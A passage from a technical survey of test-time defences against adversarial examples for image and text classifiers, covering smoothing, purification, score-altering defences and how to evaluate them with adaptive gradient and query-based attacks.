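With $T = 0.03$, the slope at 0.52 is about 7.5, close to the slope from Gaussian smoothing. In a deeper tree, a leaf's weight is the product of the sigmoids on the path to it. A boosted ensemble, which adds the scores of many trees, becomes a sum of soft trees.

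Choosing $T$ involves a trade-off. If an input passes ten tests with a weight of 0.9 at each, the leaf that the hard tree would choose gets a weight of only 0.35, and the soft tree may predict something else. Lowering $T$ makes the two trees agree but flattens the gradient again. At $T = 0.002$, the slope at 0.52 is 0.02. The soft tree also has to evaluate every leaf, while the hard tree follows a single path.

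None of these methods supplies the correct label. After smoothing, the attacked input at 0.49 has a slope of about 7.8 towards class A, but the smoothed classifier gives A a probability of only 0.42. The anti-adversary layer therefore takes B as its pseudo-label and moves the input further from the threshold, whereas without smoothing it left the input where it was. The result is B in both cases, but smoothing requires many more evaluations. Likewise, surrogate slopes, differentiable copies and query estimates let a label-preserving defence run, but the defence still keeps the classifier's wrong label.

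### Text classifiers

A text classifier looks up a vector for each word or word fragment and processes the vectors with a neural network. The loss has an ordinary gradient with respect to those vectors, but a word has no slope. The gradient can still rank possible substitutions. Replacing a word with vector $e_{\text{old}}$ by one with vector $e_{\text{new}}$ changes an objective $J$ by approximately

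$$(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})^\top \nabla_e J$$

Word vectors lie far apart compared with the changes an image defence makes, so this estimate is rough, and a developer should test the best few candidates with a forward pass. A developer who controls the whole network could instead shift the vectors directly, without converting them back into words.

The limits on perturbation size used for images do not carry over to text. An attacker changes text by swapping words or characters, and one swap can move the text's embedding vector a long way. The defence would need its own definition of a small change and a check that the repaired sentence still means the same thing.

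### Querying a model behind an interface

If an interface returns scores, a defender can estimate the gradient by central differences, raising and lowering each input value in turn. This takes 6,144 queries per step for a CIFAR-10 image. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet and CLIP models, it takes 301,056. At their usual settings, the four defences would need the following numbers of queries for their gradients alone:

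| Defence | Gradient computations per image | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 12,288 |
| Hedge Defense, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 122,880 |
| CODIP, CIFAR-10 with ten classes | 300 | 1,843,200 |
| TTC, 224 × 224 pixels | 2 | 602,112 |

TTC would also need the interface to return embeddings. An attacker using Square Attack needs at most 5,000 queries for each image they want to change, while the defender has to make queries for every image that arrives, attacked or not.

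Random directions need fewer queries but give a noisier answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, use the estimate

$$\hat\nabla \ell(x) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{d}{\mu}\big(\ell(x+\mu u_i) - \ell(x)\big)\,u_i$$

where $d$ is the number of input values, $\mu$ is a small distance and each $u_i$ is a random direction of length 1. The variance grows in proportion to $d/q$. For a linear loss with equal-sized weights, 192 directions on a CIFAR-10 image give about 60% of the signs correctly, so a signed step has about a fifth of its intended effect.

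### Borrowing another model's gradient

A defender can avoid these queries by using a local model's gradient in place of the hidden model's. This works only if the two gradients point in similar directions. Wang and colleagues, whose defence protects images before publication, measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of several local networks and those of an unseen transformer on CIFAR-10. The similarity was 0.005 and 0.012 for two ordinarily trained networks, and between 0.21 and 0.49 for three adversarially trained ones.

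Random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the ordinarily trained networks provided almost no guidance. For a linear loss, a step with a cosine of 0.49 changes the loss about half as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient. Matching that would take nearly 1,000 random queries per step.

Size was a poor guide to choosing the local network. A network with 11.2 million parameters gave the highest similarity, slightly ahead of one with 356 million. The results may not carry over to an ordinarily trained target, because the transformer in this test was itself robust.

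Models that were not trained for robustness have little in common even when their designs are related. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting in the Dark*, found a gradient similarity of only about 0.0006 between different architectures on ImageNet images. Their method, BETA, mixes the two models' predictions instead:

$$p_H = \alpha\, p_{\text{local}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{hidden}}$$

BETA adds a learned pattern to the image to lower the entropy of $p_H$, and backpropagates only through the local model. The hidden model's prediction is treated as a constant, but it still affects the direction of the gradient by penalising patterns that make the local model confident in a different class. Each image requires one query to the hidden model.

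On images with natural corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, BETA raised a vision transformer's average accuracy from 55.5% to 62.6%. A standard gradient-free search lowered it to 54.5%, using 28 queries per image. On low-contrast images, the search cut accuracy from 32.6% to 4.1% because, without labels, it found patterns that made the model confident in wrong answers. On a commercial service, BETA gained 5.2 points for $0.40, while a query-based search needed more than $100 for a similar gain.

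These tests involve no attacker. Like Dent, BETA lowers entropy, so it tends to reinforce confident predictions, whether right or wrong. It solves the access problem at a reasonable price, but a defence against adversarial examples would need a different objective.

### Smoothing the classifier and voting

Randomised smoothing uses no classifier gradient at all. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If the most common label has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up $p_B$, no change with a Euclidean length below

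$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result of the vote. The guarantee holds for any base classifier, including a tree or a service that returns only labels, and against any attack. In practice the defender estimates the probabilities from samples, so there is a small, chosen chance that a certificate is wrong.

In the threshold example, an input at 0.52 has $p_A = 0.655$ and $R = 0.02$, exactly its distance to the threshold. At 0.49, the vote certifies the wrong label, B, with a radius of 0.01. Smoothing cannot move a boundary that is already simple, but it helps with small pockets of error. If a classifier returned B only between 0.49 and 0.51 and A everywhere else, the vote at 0.5 would return A with probability 0.84.

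Ordinary classifiers handle noisy images badly. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothing in practice requires a base classifier trained on noisy or adversarial examples, which rules out most models that are already trained. To avoid this requirement, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a denoising network in front of the classifier. The denoiser processes each noisy copy of the image, and the guarantee applies to the denoiser and classifier together.

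The denoiser was trained to restore the clean image and preserve the classifier's label. Preserving the label requires the classifier's gradient during training, so for a hidden classifier, the gradients of other networks were used instead. On ImageNet, with an ordinary ResNet-50 and an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, certified accuracy was 4% without a denoiser, 31% with one trained on other networks, and 33% with one trained on the ResNet-50 itself. Certified accuracy without access to the classifier was thus only two points lower on ImageNet, but it was eleven points lower on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.25 (45% against 56%).

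Salman and colleagues also applied the method to image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. They used 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each, and both of their denoisers gave better certificates than smoothing alone. The small number of copies limits the radius that can be certified. At $\sigma = 0.25$ and 99.9% confidence, the certified radius is only about 0.37 even if all 100 copies receive the same label. With 10,000 copies, the maximum is 0.80.

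### Training the denoiser through queries

When no suitable substitute network exists, as may happen with specialised medical images, the defender can estimate the missing gradient during training. Zhang, Yao and colleagues first tried this directly, using 192 random directions per image. With estimated rather than true gradients, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 fell from 30.22% to 5.06%, and clean accuracy from 71.80% to 44.81%.

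They then inserted an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, between the denoiser and the classifier. The decoder and the hidden classifier together form a new hidden model whose input is the code. The code has 192 values instead of 3,072, so changing each one in turn becomes affordable:

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, $\ell_2$ 0.5 |
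|---|---|---|
| True gradients, no autoencoder | 71.80% | 30.22% |
| 192 random directions, no autoencoder | 44.81% | 5.06% |
| 20 random directions, with autoencoder | 42.72% | 17.85% |
| 192 random directions, with autoencoder | 63.13% | 27.84% |
| Each of 192 code values in turn | 72.23% | 35.50% |
| True gradients, with autoencoder | 75.97% | 38.50% |

The version that changes each code value even outperforms true gradients without an autoencoder, because compression removes some noise. Too much compression, however, lowers clean accuracy. On STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs, the same method certified more images than true gradients without an autoencoder (26.70% against 21.61%), but its clean accuracy was 7.7 points lower.

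The queries all occur during training, but at 193 per image, one pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes nearly 10 million, and the published schedule has 600 passes. That is practical for an organisation with its own copy of a sealed model, but much less practical for a customer who pays per query.

### Ready-made denoisers

A diffusion model trained on similar images removes the need for this training. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier and changed neither. They match the noise levels by finding the diffusion time at which

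$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

and then denoise the image in a single step, where DiffPure runs the whole denoising process. The single step is faster and also gave higher accuracy. Their explanation is that each further step adds a little new noise and can only destroy information about the original image.

On ImageNet, the method certified 71.1% of images at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, with 82.8% clean accuracy. The certified share fell to 54.3% at a limit of 1.0 and 29.5% at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 63.0% of images at a limit of 0.5. This is well above the 35.50% in the table, but Carlini and colleagues used a stronger classifier and extra training data.

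An $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 is small for a large photograph. An attacker who spreads it evenly over 150,528 values can change each by only a third of one brightness level, so these certificates do not cover the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255. Certification is also slow because it uses 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image and 100,000 of each CIFAR-10 image. At the reported speed of 825 CIFAR-10 images per second, one CIFAR-10 certificate takes about two minutes. Returning a label without a certificate takes far fewer copies.

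Some of the remaining loss comes from the denoiser, which sometimes adds content that was not in the original image. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang and Kim, 2024) uses the classifier's confidence to identify images altered in this way and fine-tunes the classifier on the rest. This improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the defender must be able to train the classifier.

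The guarantee would still hold for a tree or nearest-neighbour model on tabular data, but the defender would need a denoiser for such data and a reason to measure attacks by Euclidean length. DiffPure and ADP also work without the classifier's gradient, but they offer no certificate.

### Using the gradient during training only

A purifier can also learn from gradients and then run without them. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, start with a clean training image $x$ and its true label $y$ and move the image to a safer position:

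$$x^{k} = \Pi\Big(x^{k-1} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{k-1},y)\big)\Big)$$

This step is the same as the anti-adversary layer's, except that it uses the true label instead of the pseudo-label. It produces a safer version of the image, and a purifier is then trained to turn an attacked version of the original image into that safer version. At test time, the purifier needs neither a label nor the classifier's gradient.

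When they used the true labels to move CIFAR-10 training images five steps in the safe direction, an ordinarily trained network's accuracy under attack rose from 0.18% to 96.78%. A purifier gains much less because it has to estimate that direction from the attacked image alone. With DISCO, an existing purifier, accuracy under PGD was 73.13% when the training target was the clean image, 86.10% when the target was one step further in the safe direction, and 56.21% when it was seven steps further.

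Those attacks did not account for the purifier. A stronger attack, which approximates the purifier's gradient, left accuracy at 47.37% with the clean target and 56.34% with the one-step target. Yeh and colleagues had trained the purifier using gradients from a different network than the classifier in that test. A defender could therefore try placing a purifier trained with a neural network's gradients in front of a classifier that has no gradient, such as a tree, though the results for neural networks do not show how well a tree would classify the purified inputs.

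The full method combines this purifier with a diffusion model. Under an attack that averages gradients over the diffusion model's randomness, it scored 53.12% and DiffPure 46.88%. The attack took 22,722 seconds per image against the new defence and 3,633 against DiffPure. Yeh and colleagues present the longer attack time as an advantage, but they warn that their approximate gradients may overstate the defence's robustness. Their own test of DiffPure supports this caution, because its measured accuracy on 64 CIFAR-10 images fell from 76.56% to 64.06% when they computed its gradient at each of its 100 denoising steps instead of once for the whole process.

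### Changing the scores that users see

The owner of a service can leave the input alone and alter the scores it returns. *Dashed Line Defense* needs only the finished scores, so it works with any model that produces them. Let $m$ be the gap between the two highest scores. The defence divides the possible gaps into intervals of length $\tau$, and $b = \tau\lfloor m/\tau \rfloor$ is the start of the interval that contains $m$. It then changes the top score so that the visible gap is one of

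$$m_{\text{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)(m-b), \qquad m_{\text{low}} = b + h\tau - h(m-b)$$

Narrow alternating strips within each interval determine which formula applies. As the true gap falls, the visible gap falls on the upper line and rises on the lower line.

With the published settings of $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, a true gap of 2.1 appears as 1.17. If the attacker finds a better image with a true gap of 0.9, the gap appears as 1.53. The new image looks worse, so a standard search rejects it. An attacker who reverses direction has the same problem on the upper line.

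In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, Square Attack with 2,500 queries reduced an undefended WideResNet-50 to 1.6% accuracy. The defence kept accuracy at 72.3% under the same attack and at 60.9% under the most effective of three variants that sometimes accepted apparently worse images or reversed direction. The better version of an earlier defence by Chen and colleagues fell to 36.8% accuracy when the attacker reversed direction.

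The defence never changes the predicted label, so it has no effect on attacks that use only labels, as the paper states. It is useful where an attacker must rely on scores, but a service that can return labels alone could simply withhold the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) has the same limitation because it multiplies all the logits by a random positive number before returning them, which hides their true size but keeps their order.

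*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* changes the scores too, but has to differentiate the classifier to do so. It computes the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input value. From this it derives a target for the gradient that the returned probabilities should imply,

$$-J^\top J\,\nabla_z m$$

where $z$ is the vector of logits and $m$ is now the gap between the two highest probabilities. An attacker who estimates a gradient from the returned probabilities should then get a misleading direction. For a decision tree $J$ is zero, the target is zero, and the method has no direction in which to mislead anyone. A company that resells access to someone else's model cannot compute $J$ at all.

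On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the method cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.38% to 30.71% within 1,000 queries. The paper reports about 15% extra inference time, which is surprisingly low because a backward pass usually takes at least as long as a forward pass, so developers should measure it on their own systems. The returned probabilities also differ considerably from the real ones, with the absolute changes across an image's classes adding up to 0.58 on average for ImageNet. This would matter to any user who relies on the confidence values.

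There is little evidence that the defence works against attackers who know how it operates. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the better of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 30.12% of images, while the standard Square Attack with an $\ell_\infty$ limit succeeded on 33.83%. Since the adaptive attacks did no better than a standard one, they probably did not find the defence's weakness. Like Dashed Line Defense, the method does not hinder attacks that use only the model's predicted labels.

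## Testing whether the defended model is more robust

A gradient-based defence is harder to test than an ordinary classifier because it computes gradients before the classifier makes a prediction. The attacker's gradient has to pass through those computations, and it can be incomplete, reversed or zero even when the base classifier's gradient is good. The defence can therefore cause gradient masking.

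### The derivative of a defence step

Suppose a defence lowers an objective $J$ with a plain gradient step of size $\eta$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\nabla J(x_t)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_t$ gives

$$\frac{\partial x_{t+1}}{\partial x_t} = I - \eta\,H(x_t)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. After $T$ steps, the gradient that an attacker needs is

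$$\nabla_{x_0} L = \big(I-\eta H(x_0)\big)\big(I-\eta H(x_1)\big)\cdots\big(I-\eta H(x_{T-1})\big)\,\nabla_{x_T} L$$

*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) gives this derivation for purifiers that run an optimisation at test time. If $J$ depends on the classifier's output, $H$ contains the classifier's second derivatives as well as products of its first derivatives, so a complete gradient attack has to differentiate the classifier twice. For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has about 9.4 million entries, but software can multiply it by a vector using a second backward pass, without building the matrix.

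Omitting $H$ can make a weak defence look strong. An example is the linear classifier with margin $2x_1 - x_2$ and the consistency objective $J = 9(x_1-x_2)^2$ used earlier to illustrate SOAP. This time the defence takes one plain gradient step with $\eta = 1/36$, which replaces both features by their average. The input $(0.1, 0.04)$ becomes $(0.07, 0.07)$, which has a margin of 0.07 and the label A.

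An attacker who ignores $H$ uses the classifier's gradient at the repaired input, $(2, -1)$. With a limit of 0.1, this attacker lowers the first feature and raises the second, which gives $(0, 0.14)$. The average is still 0.07, so the attack achieves nothing. The full derivative is

$$I - \eta H = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying it by $(2, -1)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. An attacker who knows this lowers both features, so the input becomes $(0, -0.06)$. The defence averages the two features to $-0.03$, and the label changes to B.

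The effect compounds over repeated steps, because each step multiplies the attacker's gradient by $1-\eta h$ along a direction in which $J$ has curvature $h$. If $\eta h$ is 0.9, five steps shrink the gradient by a factor of 100,000. If it is 1.5, a single step reverses the gradient, and an attacker who leaves out $H$ moves the wrong way. If it is −1, the gradient doubles with each step and grows by a factor of about a trillion over 40 steps, the number that Mao and colleagues' defence typically takes.

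### What a signed step conceals

The anti-adversary layer, Hedge Defense, SOAP, AID-Purifier and TTC use only the sign of each gradient entry:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla J(x_t)\big)$$

The sign of each gradient entry is constant except where the entry passes through zero, so the sign's derivative is zero almost everywhere. The derivative of the whole step is therefore exactly $I$, whatever the classifier's second derivatives are. Where an entry changes sign, the output value jumps by $2\alpha$, which the derivative does not capture. For the anti-adversary layer's usual steps of 0.15, the pixel value jumps by 0.3.

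In the linear example, two such steps turn a margin $m$ into $m + 0.9$ if $m$ is positive and $m - 0.9$ if it is negative. An input with a margin of 0.01 therefore has a defended margin of 0.91, and the slope of the defended margin with respect to the base margin is 1. An evaluator who divides the defended margin by the slope to estimate the distance to the decision boundary would conclude that the attacker must lower the base margin by 0.91, when just over 0.01 is enough. PGD on the margin still moves in the right direction here. With a nonlinear classifier, the jumps can occur in many places, so an exact gradient does not guarantee a strong attack, and the evaluator also needs attacks that use no gradient.

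### Approximating the defence and averaging over randomness

An attacker can handle steps that have no useful derivative with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the surrogate-derivative method described earlier for quantised networks. A purifier $g$ returns an image close to the one it received, so the simplest substitute for it is the identity:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big) \approx \nabla_u L\big(f(u)\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

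The attacker takes the classifier's gradient at the purified image and applies it to the unpurified one. This replaces the purifier with the identity function, which should be done only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used a substitute in the forward pass, the attack became many times less effective or failed completely.

The identity is the exact derivative of a signed step without clipping almost everywhere. Using it for a plain gradient step leaves out $H$, which is the mistake the first attacker makes in the averaging example. A failed BPDA attack that uses the identity is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

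Random defences need a further tool, expectation over transformation (EOT). If $r$ stands for the defence's random choices, the attacker averages the gradients from $n$ separate runs:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x)\big)$$

The average points towards changes that work for most random choices rather than just one. As Wesego and Rooshenas point out, it does not restore missing second derivatives, because every run in the average leaves them out.

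### Nine defences re-tested in 2022

Croce and colleagues combined these tools to re-test nine published defences. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control). The attacker had full access except to the state of the random number generator. The table omits the anti-adversary layer and Hedge Defense, which also failed to improve on their base classifiers.

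| Defence | Robust accuracy, reported | Robust accuracy, re-measured | Base classifier alone | Running time relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| SOAP | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues' contrastive reversal | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
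| ADP | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

SODEF adds a layer that solves a differential equation, and ATLD+ takes one step to make an image look clean to a discriminator. Croce and colleagues measured 34.5% for closed-loop control when they reproduced the original attack, whereas the defence's developers had reported 50%.

Each defence's original evaluation was inadequate for a different reason. SOAP's reported accuracy of 51.02% was measured on adversarial examples made with a one-step attack on the base classifier. In its original tests, one-step attacks often did more damage than the multi-step attack PGD, which is a sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues attacked the whole defence, averaging the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images so that the attack pushed every stage of the repair towards an error. After 1,000 iterations, SOAP's accuracy fell to 3.7%.

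One attack on closed-loop control treated the finished offsets as constants and differentiated only the last forward pass. It cut accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5% with PGD and to 5.6% with APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. The method's developers had argued that an attack on the full defence was infeasible because it would have to differentiate the optimisation that sets the offsets, but this much cruder attack skipped that step.

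ADP's developers didn't need to use BPDA, because their purifier consists of forward passes through a score network, which an attacker can differentiate directly. Ten steps of APGD, each averaging 200 gradients, reduced ADP's accuracy from the reported 69.71% to 33.7%. ATLD+ misclassified examples made on another adversarially trained network more often than examples made on its own base classifier, which suggested that the base classifier masked its gradients. An attack with 100 restarts then broke both ATLD+ and its base classifier.

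The AID-Purifier results show that attacking only the base classifier can overstate a defence's robustness. On CIFAR-10, the defended model's accuracy was 56.0% on examples transferred from the base classifier, 6.7 points above the base, but a direct attack left it 5.5 points below the base. On CIFAR-100, the base scored 23.3%, while the defended model scored 32.3% under transfer and 18.2% under direct attack. The defence did help on SVHN with a perturbation limit of 12/255, where the base scored 10.5% and the defended model still scored 25.0% after a longer attack with ten restarts. However, that base classifier was unusually weak, and ordinary adversarial training gives more than 40% on the same data.

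Mao and colleagues' defence compares an image with others in its batch, so Croce and colleagues let the attacker alter the whole batch. They also reduced the batch from 512 images to 50 to fit their hardware. Because either choice might have unfairly weakened the defence, they built another version with comparison images that the attacker could neither see nor change. Under transferred attacks, this version did no better than the base classifier. Fixing the random choices in the original version lowered its accuracy from 58.4% to 56.4%, so randomness had provided a little of its robustness.

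None of the five defences built on a robust base classifier made it more robust. Robust accuracy fell by between one and 5.5 percentage points. The smallest loss amounts to ten images in 1,000, so it is safer to conclude that these defences did not help than that they did harm. The other four started from bases with almost no robustness and gained some. In the study's slides, Croce and colleagues conclude that such gains are smaller than those from adversarial training. ADP's 33.7% is the largest, and a better attack might lower it.

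### Counting clean images as attacked ones

By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when an attack fails. This inflated Hedge Defense's results and accounts for part of the gains reported for SODEF and for Mao and colleagues' defence. AutoAttack also returns the original image when the base classifier mislabels it from the start.

Suppose a base classifier labels 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly and 600 of them under attack. The software returns 300 adversarial images and 700 unaltered ones. A defence that corrects the labels of 30 adversarial images, and doesn't change the labels of clean images, appears to raise robust accuracy from 60% to 63%. But the 600 images that survived the attack have perturbed versions that the base classifier nearly misclassified. If the defence causes 30 of those to be misclassified, its robust accuracy is 60%, the same as the base classifier's.

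The remedy is to save the perturbed image with the highest loss for every input, whether or not it fooled the base classifier. This lowered accuracy under transferred attacks from 60.9% to 52.2% for SODEF and from 67.0% to 63.9% for Mao and colleagues' defence, which still looked better than the base classifier's 59.4%. Only the attack on the full defence removed the rest of the gain.

AutoAttack also stops increasing the loss once the label has changed, so even its successful examples lie close to the decision boundary, and a defence can easily push them back across it.

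### A missing gradient path in CLIPure

In a more recent case, the result depended on one setting in the code. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) cleans up CLIP's embedding of an image instead of its pixels. One version, CLIPure-Cos, raises the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the embedding of "a photo of a.", a description with no class name. The other, CLIPure-Diff, uses a diffusion model of image embeddings. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the paper reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks of 91.1% for CLIPure-Cos and 88.0% for CLIPure-Diff. CLIPure-Cos therefore seemed to beat the best adversarially trained networks by a wide margin, while taking only 1.14 times as long as CLIP alone.

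PyTorch, the software library used, by default returns a gradient without recording how it depends on the input. The defence works as intended with this default, but an attack that differentiates through the defence treats the inner gradient as a constant, so the factor $I-\eta H$ becomes $I$. Setting `create_graph=True` keeps the record. When Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing gradient path and repeated the attack, the accuracy of both versions of CLIPure fell to 0.0%.

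Zhang and colleagues now note before their results that this setting caused gradient obfuscation and that the test was not a genuine adaptive attack. The same caution applies to their ImageNet figures of 72.6% and 65.0%.

For CLIPure-Cos, an attacker doesn't even need software that handles second derivatives. If $u$ is the image's embedding and $\bar t$ the text's, both scaled to length 1, and $c$ is their cosine similarity, one plain step gives

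$$u + \eta(\bar t - c\,u) = (1-\eta c)\,u + \eta\,\bar t$$

This is an ordinary formula, so any attack can differentiate it as written, along with the rescaling between steps. Replacing an inner gradient with its formula, where one exists, avoids the problem.

Wesego and Rooshenas argue that defences that optimise at test time can still be robust, despite CLIPure's failure. Their own purifier, TARO, combines a diffusion model's estimates of the clean image at several noise levels and moves the image towards the result. A second version adds a network trained to recognise typical adversarial perturbations. In the main tests, where the attacks used a one-step approximation of the purifier's gradient, the two versions that use two noise levels scored 88.27% and 86.91%. Under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole optimisation, they scored 71.09% and 87.50%.

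The second pair of figures is the better evidence, although it comes from only 128 images. From sampling error alone, the 95% margin of error is about eight points for the 71.09% figure and about six for the 87.50% figure. AAOpt, an earlier purifier from the same two researchers, scored 85.54% in this test, so the data do not show that the best TARO version improves on it.

TARO's update also contains a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the target image as fixed. An attack that keeps the stop-gradient misses part of the derivative. Wesego and Rooshenas removed it and measured 86.51% instead of 88.27%. The small difference is reassuring, but removing the stop-gradient also changes the defence's own steps. A cleaner test would keep the defence unchanged in the forward pass and restore the derivative only in the attacker's backward pass. These results include no attack on TARO by another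 group, which matters for a defence with a claimed advantage of more than ten points over adversarial training.

### Exact gradients through long purifiers

Purifiers with hundreds of steps have often not been tested with exact gradient attacks, because backpropagation normally stores every intermediate result and runs out of graphics memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) avoids this with gradient checkpointing, which stores only the image and the random noise at each step, then recomputes the steps one at a time during the backward pass. In the paper's comparison, standard backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps, while checkpointing handled 1,500 with constant graphics memory and roughly twice the running time. Storing 1,500 copies of a CIFAR-10 image at 32-bit precision takes only about 18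 megabytes.

Three purifiers were tested in front of an ordinarily trained network, using 510 CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each attack step used the average of 20 gradients, and each final score was the average of 50 runs of the defence. DiffAttack is an earlier attack that approximates the gradient through a diffusion purifier.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | BPDA with the identity | DiffAttack | Exact gradients |
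|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion, as in DiffPure | 93.33% | 86.08% | 61.57% | 42.75% |
| Discrete diffusion | 92.94% | 76.47% | 67.65% | 35.29% |
| Energy-based model, retrained | 85.69% | 49.80% | not tested | 6.08% |

For continuous diffusion, the identity approximation overstated robust accuracy by 43 percentage points. On 100 ImageNet images with a perturbation limit of 4/255, attacks using exact gradients reduced the accuracy of the same kind of purifier to 22% with one classifier and 34% with another. Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93% and 44.39% on different images.

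The energy-based purifier takes 1,500 noisy gradient steps on an energy $U$, so each step has a derivative of the form $I$ minus a multiple of the Hessian of $U$. The original network used leaky ReLUs, which have a slope of 1 for positive inputs and a small constant slope for negative ones. Its energy is therefore piecewise linear, the Hessian is zero almost everywhere, and the exact gradient is the same as BPDA with the identity. Du and colleagues measured 53.5% for this network, close to the 54.9% its developers had reported. Only when they retrained it with smooth activations did the result fall to 6.08%. The original may be just as weak, but an attack using its exact gradient cannot show this, for the same reason that the jumps in a signed step are missing from its exact derivative. An evaluator could keep the original network in the forward pass and use the smooth activations' derivatives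 in the backward pass.

Randomness affects the scoring as well as the attack. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times and scored each attack with a single run of the purifier. The accuracies were 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 runs per image, they were 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33%.

Testing errors can also make a defence look weaker than it is. If the test checks the label after every attack step and counts the first mistake as a success, a random defence has many chances to fail by accident. A defence that errs 5% of the time on a harmless image has a 99.4% chance of erring at least once in 100 independent checks. Counting the first mistake is appropriate when a real attacker can keep resubmitting images until one works. Otherwise, the evaluator should save the final image and score it with fresh random choices. Du and colleagues rescored DiffAttack's images for continuous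 diffusion this way and measured 61.57% accuracy, compared with the 46.88% that DiffAttack's developers had reported.

### An order for the tests

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined, almost all of which had already faced some kind of adaptive attack. No single attack worked on every defence, and they conclude that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The following plan, which builds on the recommendations of Croce and colleagues, is therefore a minimum. It starts with the comparisons that need the least new code.

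1. Measure the base classifier. Run AutoAttack on it with the same images and perturbation limit that the defended model will face, and record clean accuracy for both models. The base classifier's robust accuracy is the figure to beat. To avoid the label leakage seen with CLIP, count an image as robust only if the model also labels the clean version correctly. Malik and colleagues found that the published evaluation of Defend-CLIP does not correct for this.

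2. Transfer perturbed images. Attack the base classifier with several losses, keep the highest-loss image for every input, including the failures, and pass them all through the defence. Add examples from other robust networks, since these exposed ATLD+. If accuracy is no higher than the base classifier's, the evaluator can stop, because the defence has not beaten the figure from step 1.

3. Use attacks without gradients. Run the label-only RayS and the score-based Square Attack on both models. A gain under Square Attack that vanishes under RayS means that the defence has changed the scores and not the decisions. Slow defences call for a smaller sample here: 10,000 queries to SOAP take as long as about five million classifications by its base network, for a single image.

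4. Differentiate the whole system. Attack the defence and classifier together, with several losses and many restarts. Look through the code for inner gradients without `create_graph=True`, stop-gradient instructions and conversions that detach a result from its input. Then repeat the earlier finite-difference check of the gradient, this time on the defended model's own loss and with the random choices held fixed. In the averaging example, this check would have returned $(0.5, 0.5)$ where the faulty gradient was $(2, -1)$. The attacker's loss should also measure success directly. Tramèr and colleagues found losses whose maximum was not an adversarial example at all, so that even a perfect search would have failed. For CODIP, a suitable loss is the distance to the true class minus the distance to the nearest wrong one.

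5. Approximate the steps that cannot be differentiated usefully. Start with the identity, then average gradients over the intermediate images, and then try a smooth substitute for the particular step. If a purifier's loop makes gradients vanish or explode, Athalye and colleagues suggest searching only among images that the purifier would leave unchanged, which removes the loop from the calculation.

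6. Average over randomness. Increase the number of gradients in each average until accuracy stops falling; the studies above used between 4 and 200. Repeat the attack with the random choices fixed, to separate the effect of the optimisation from that of the noise. For the final score, use as many runs per image as the deployed system will use. Averaging 50 runs stabilises the result, but it describes a defence that takes 50 times as much computation.

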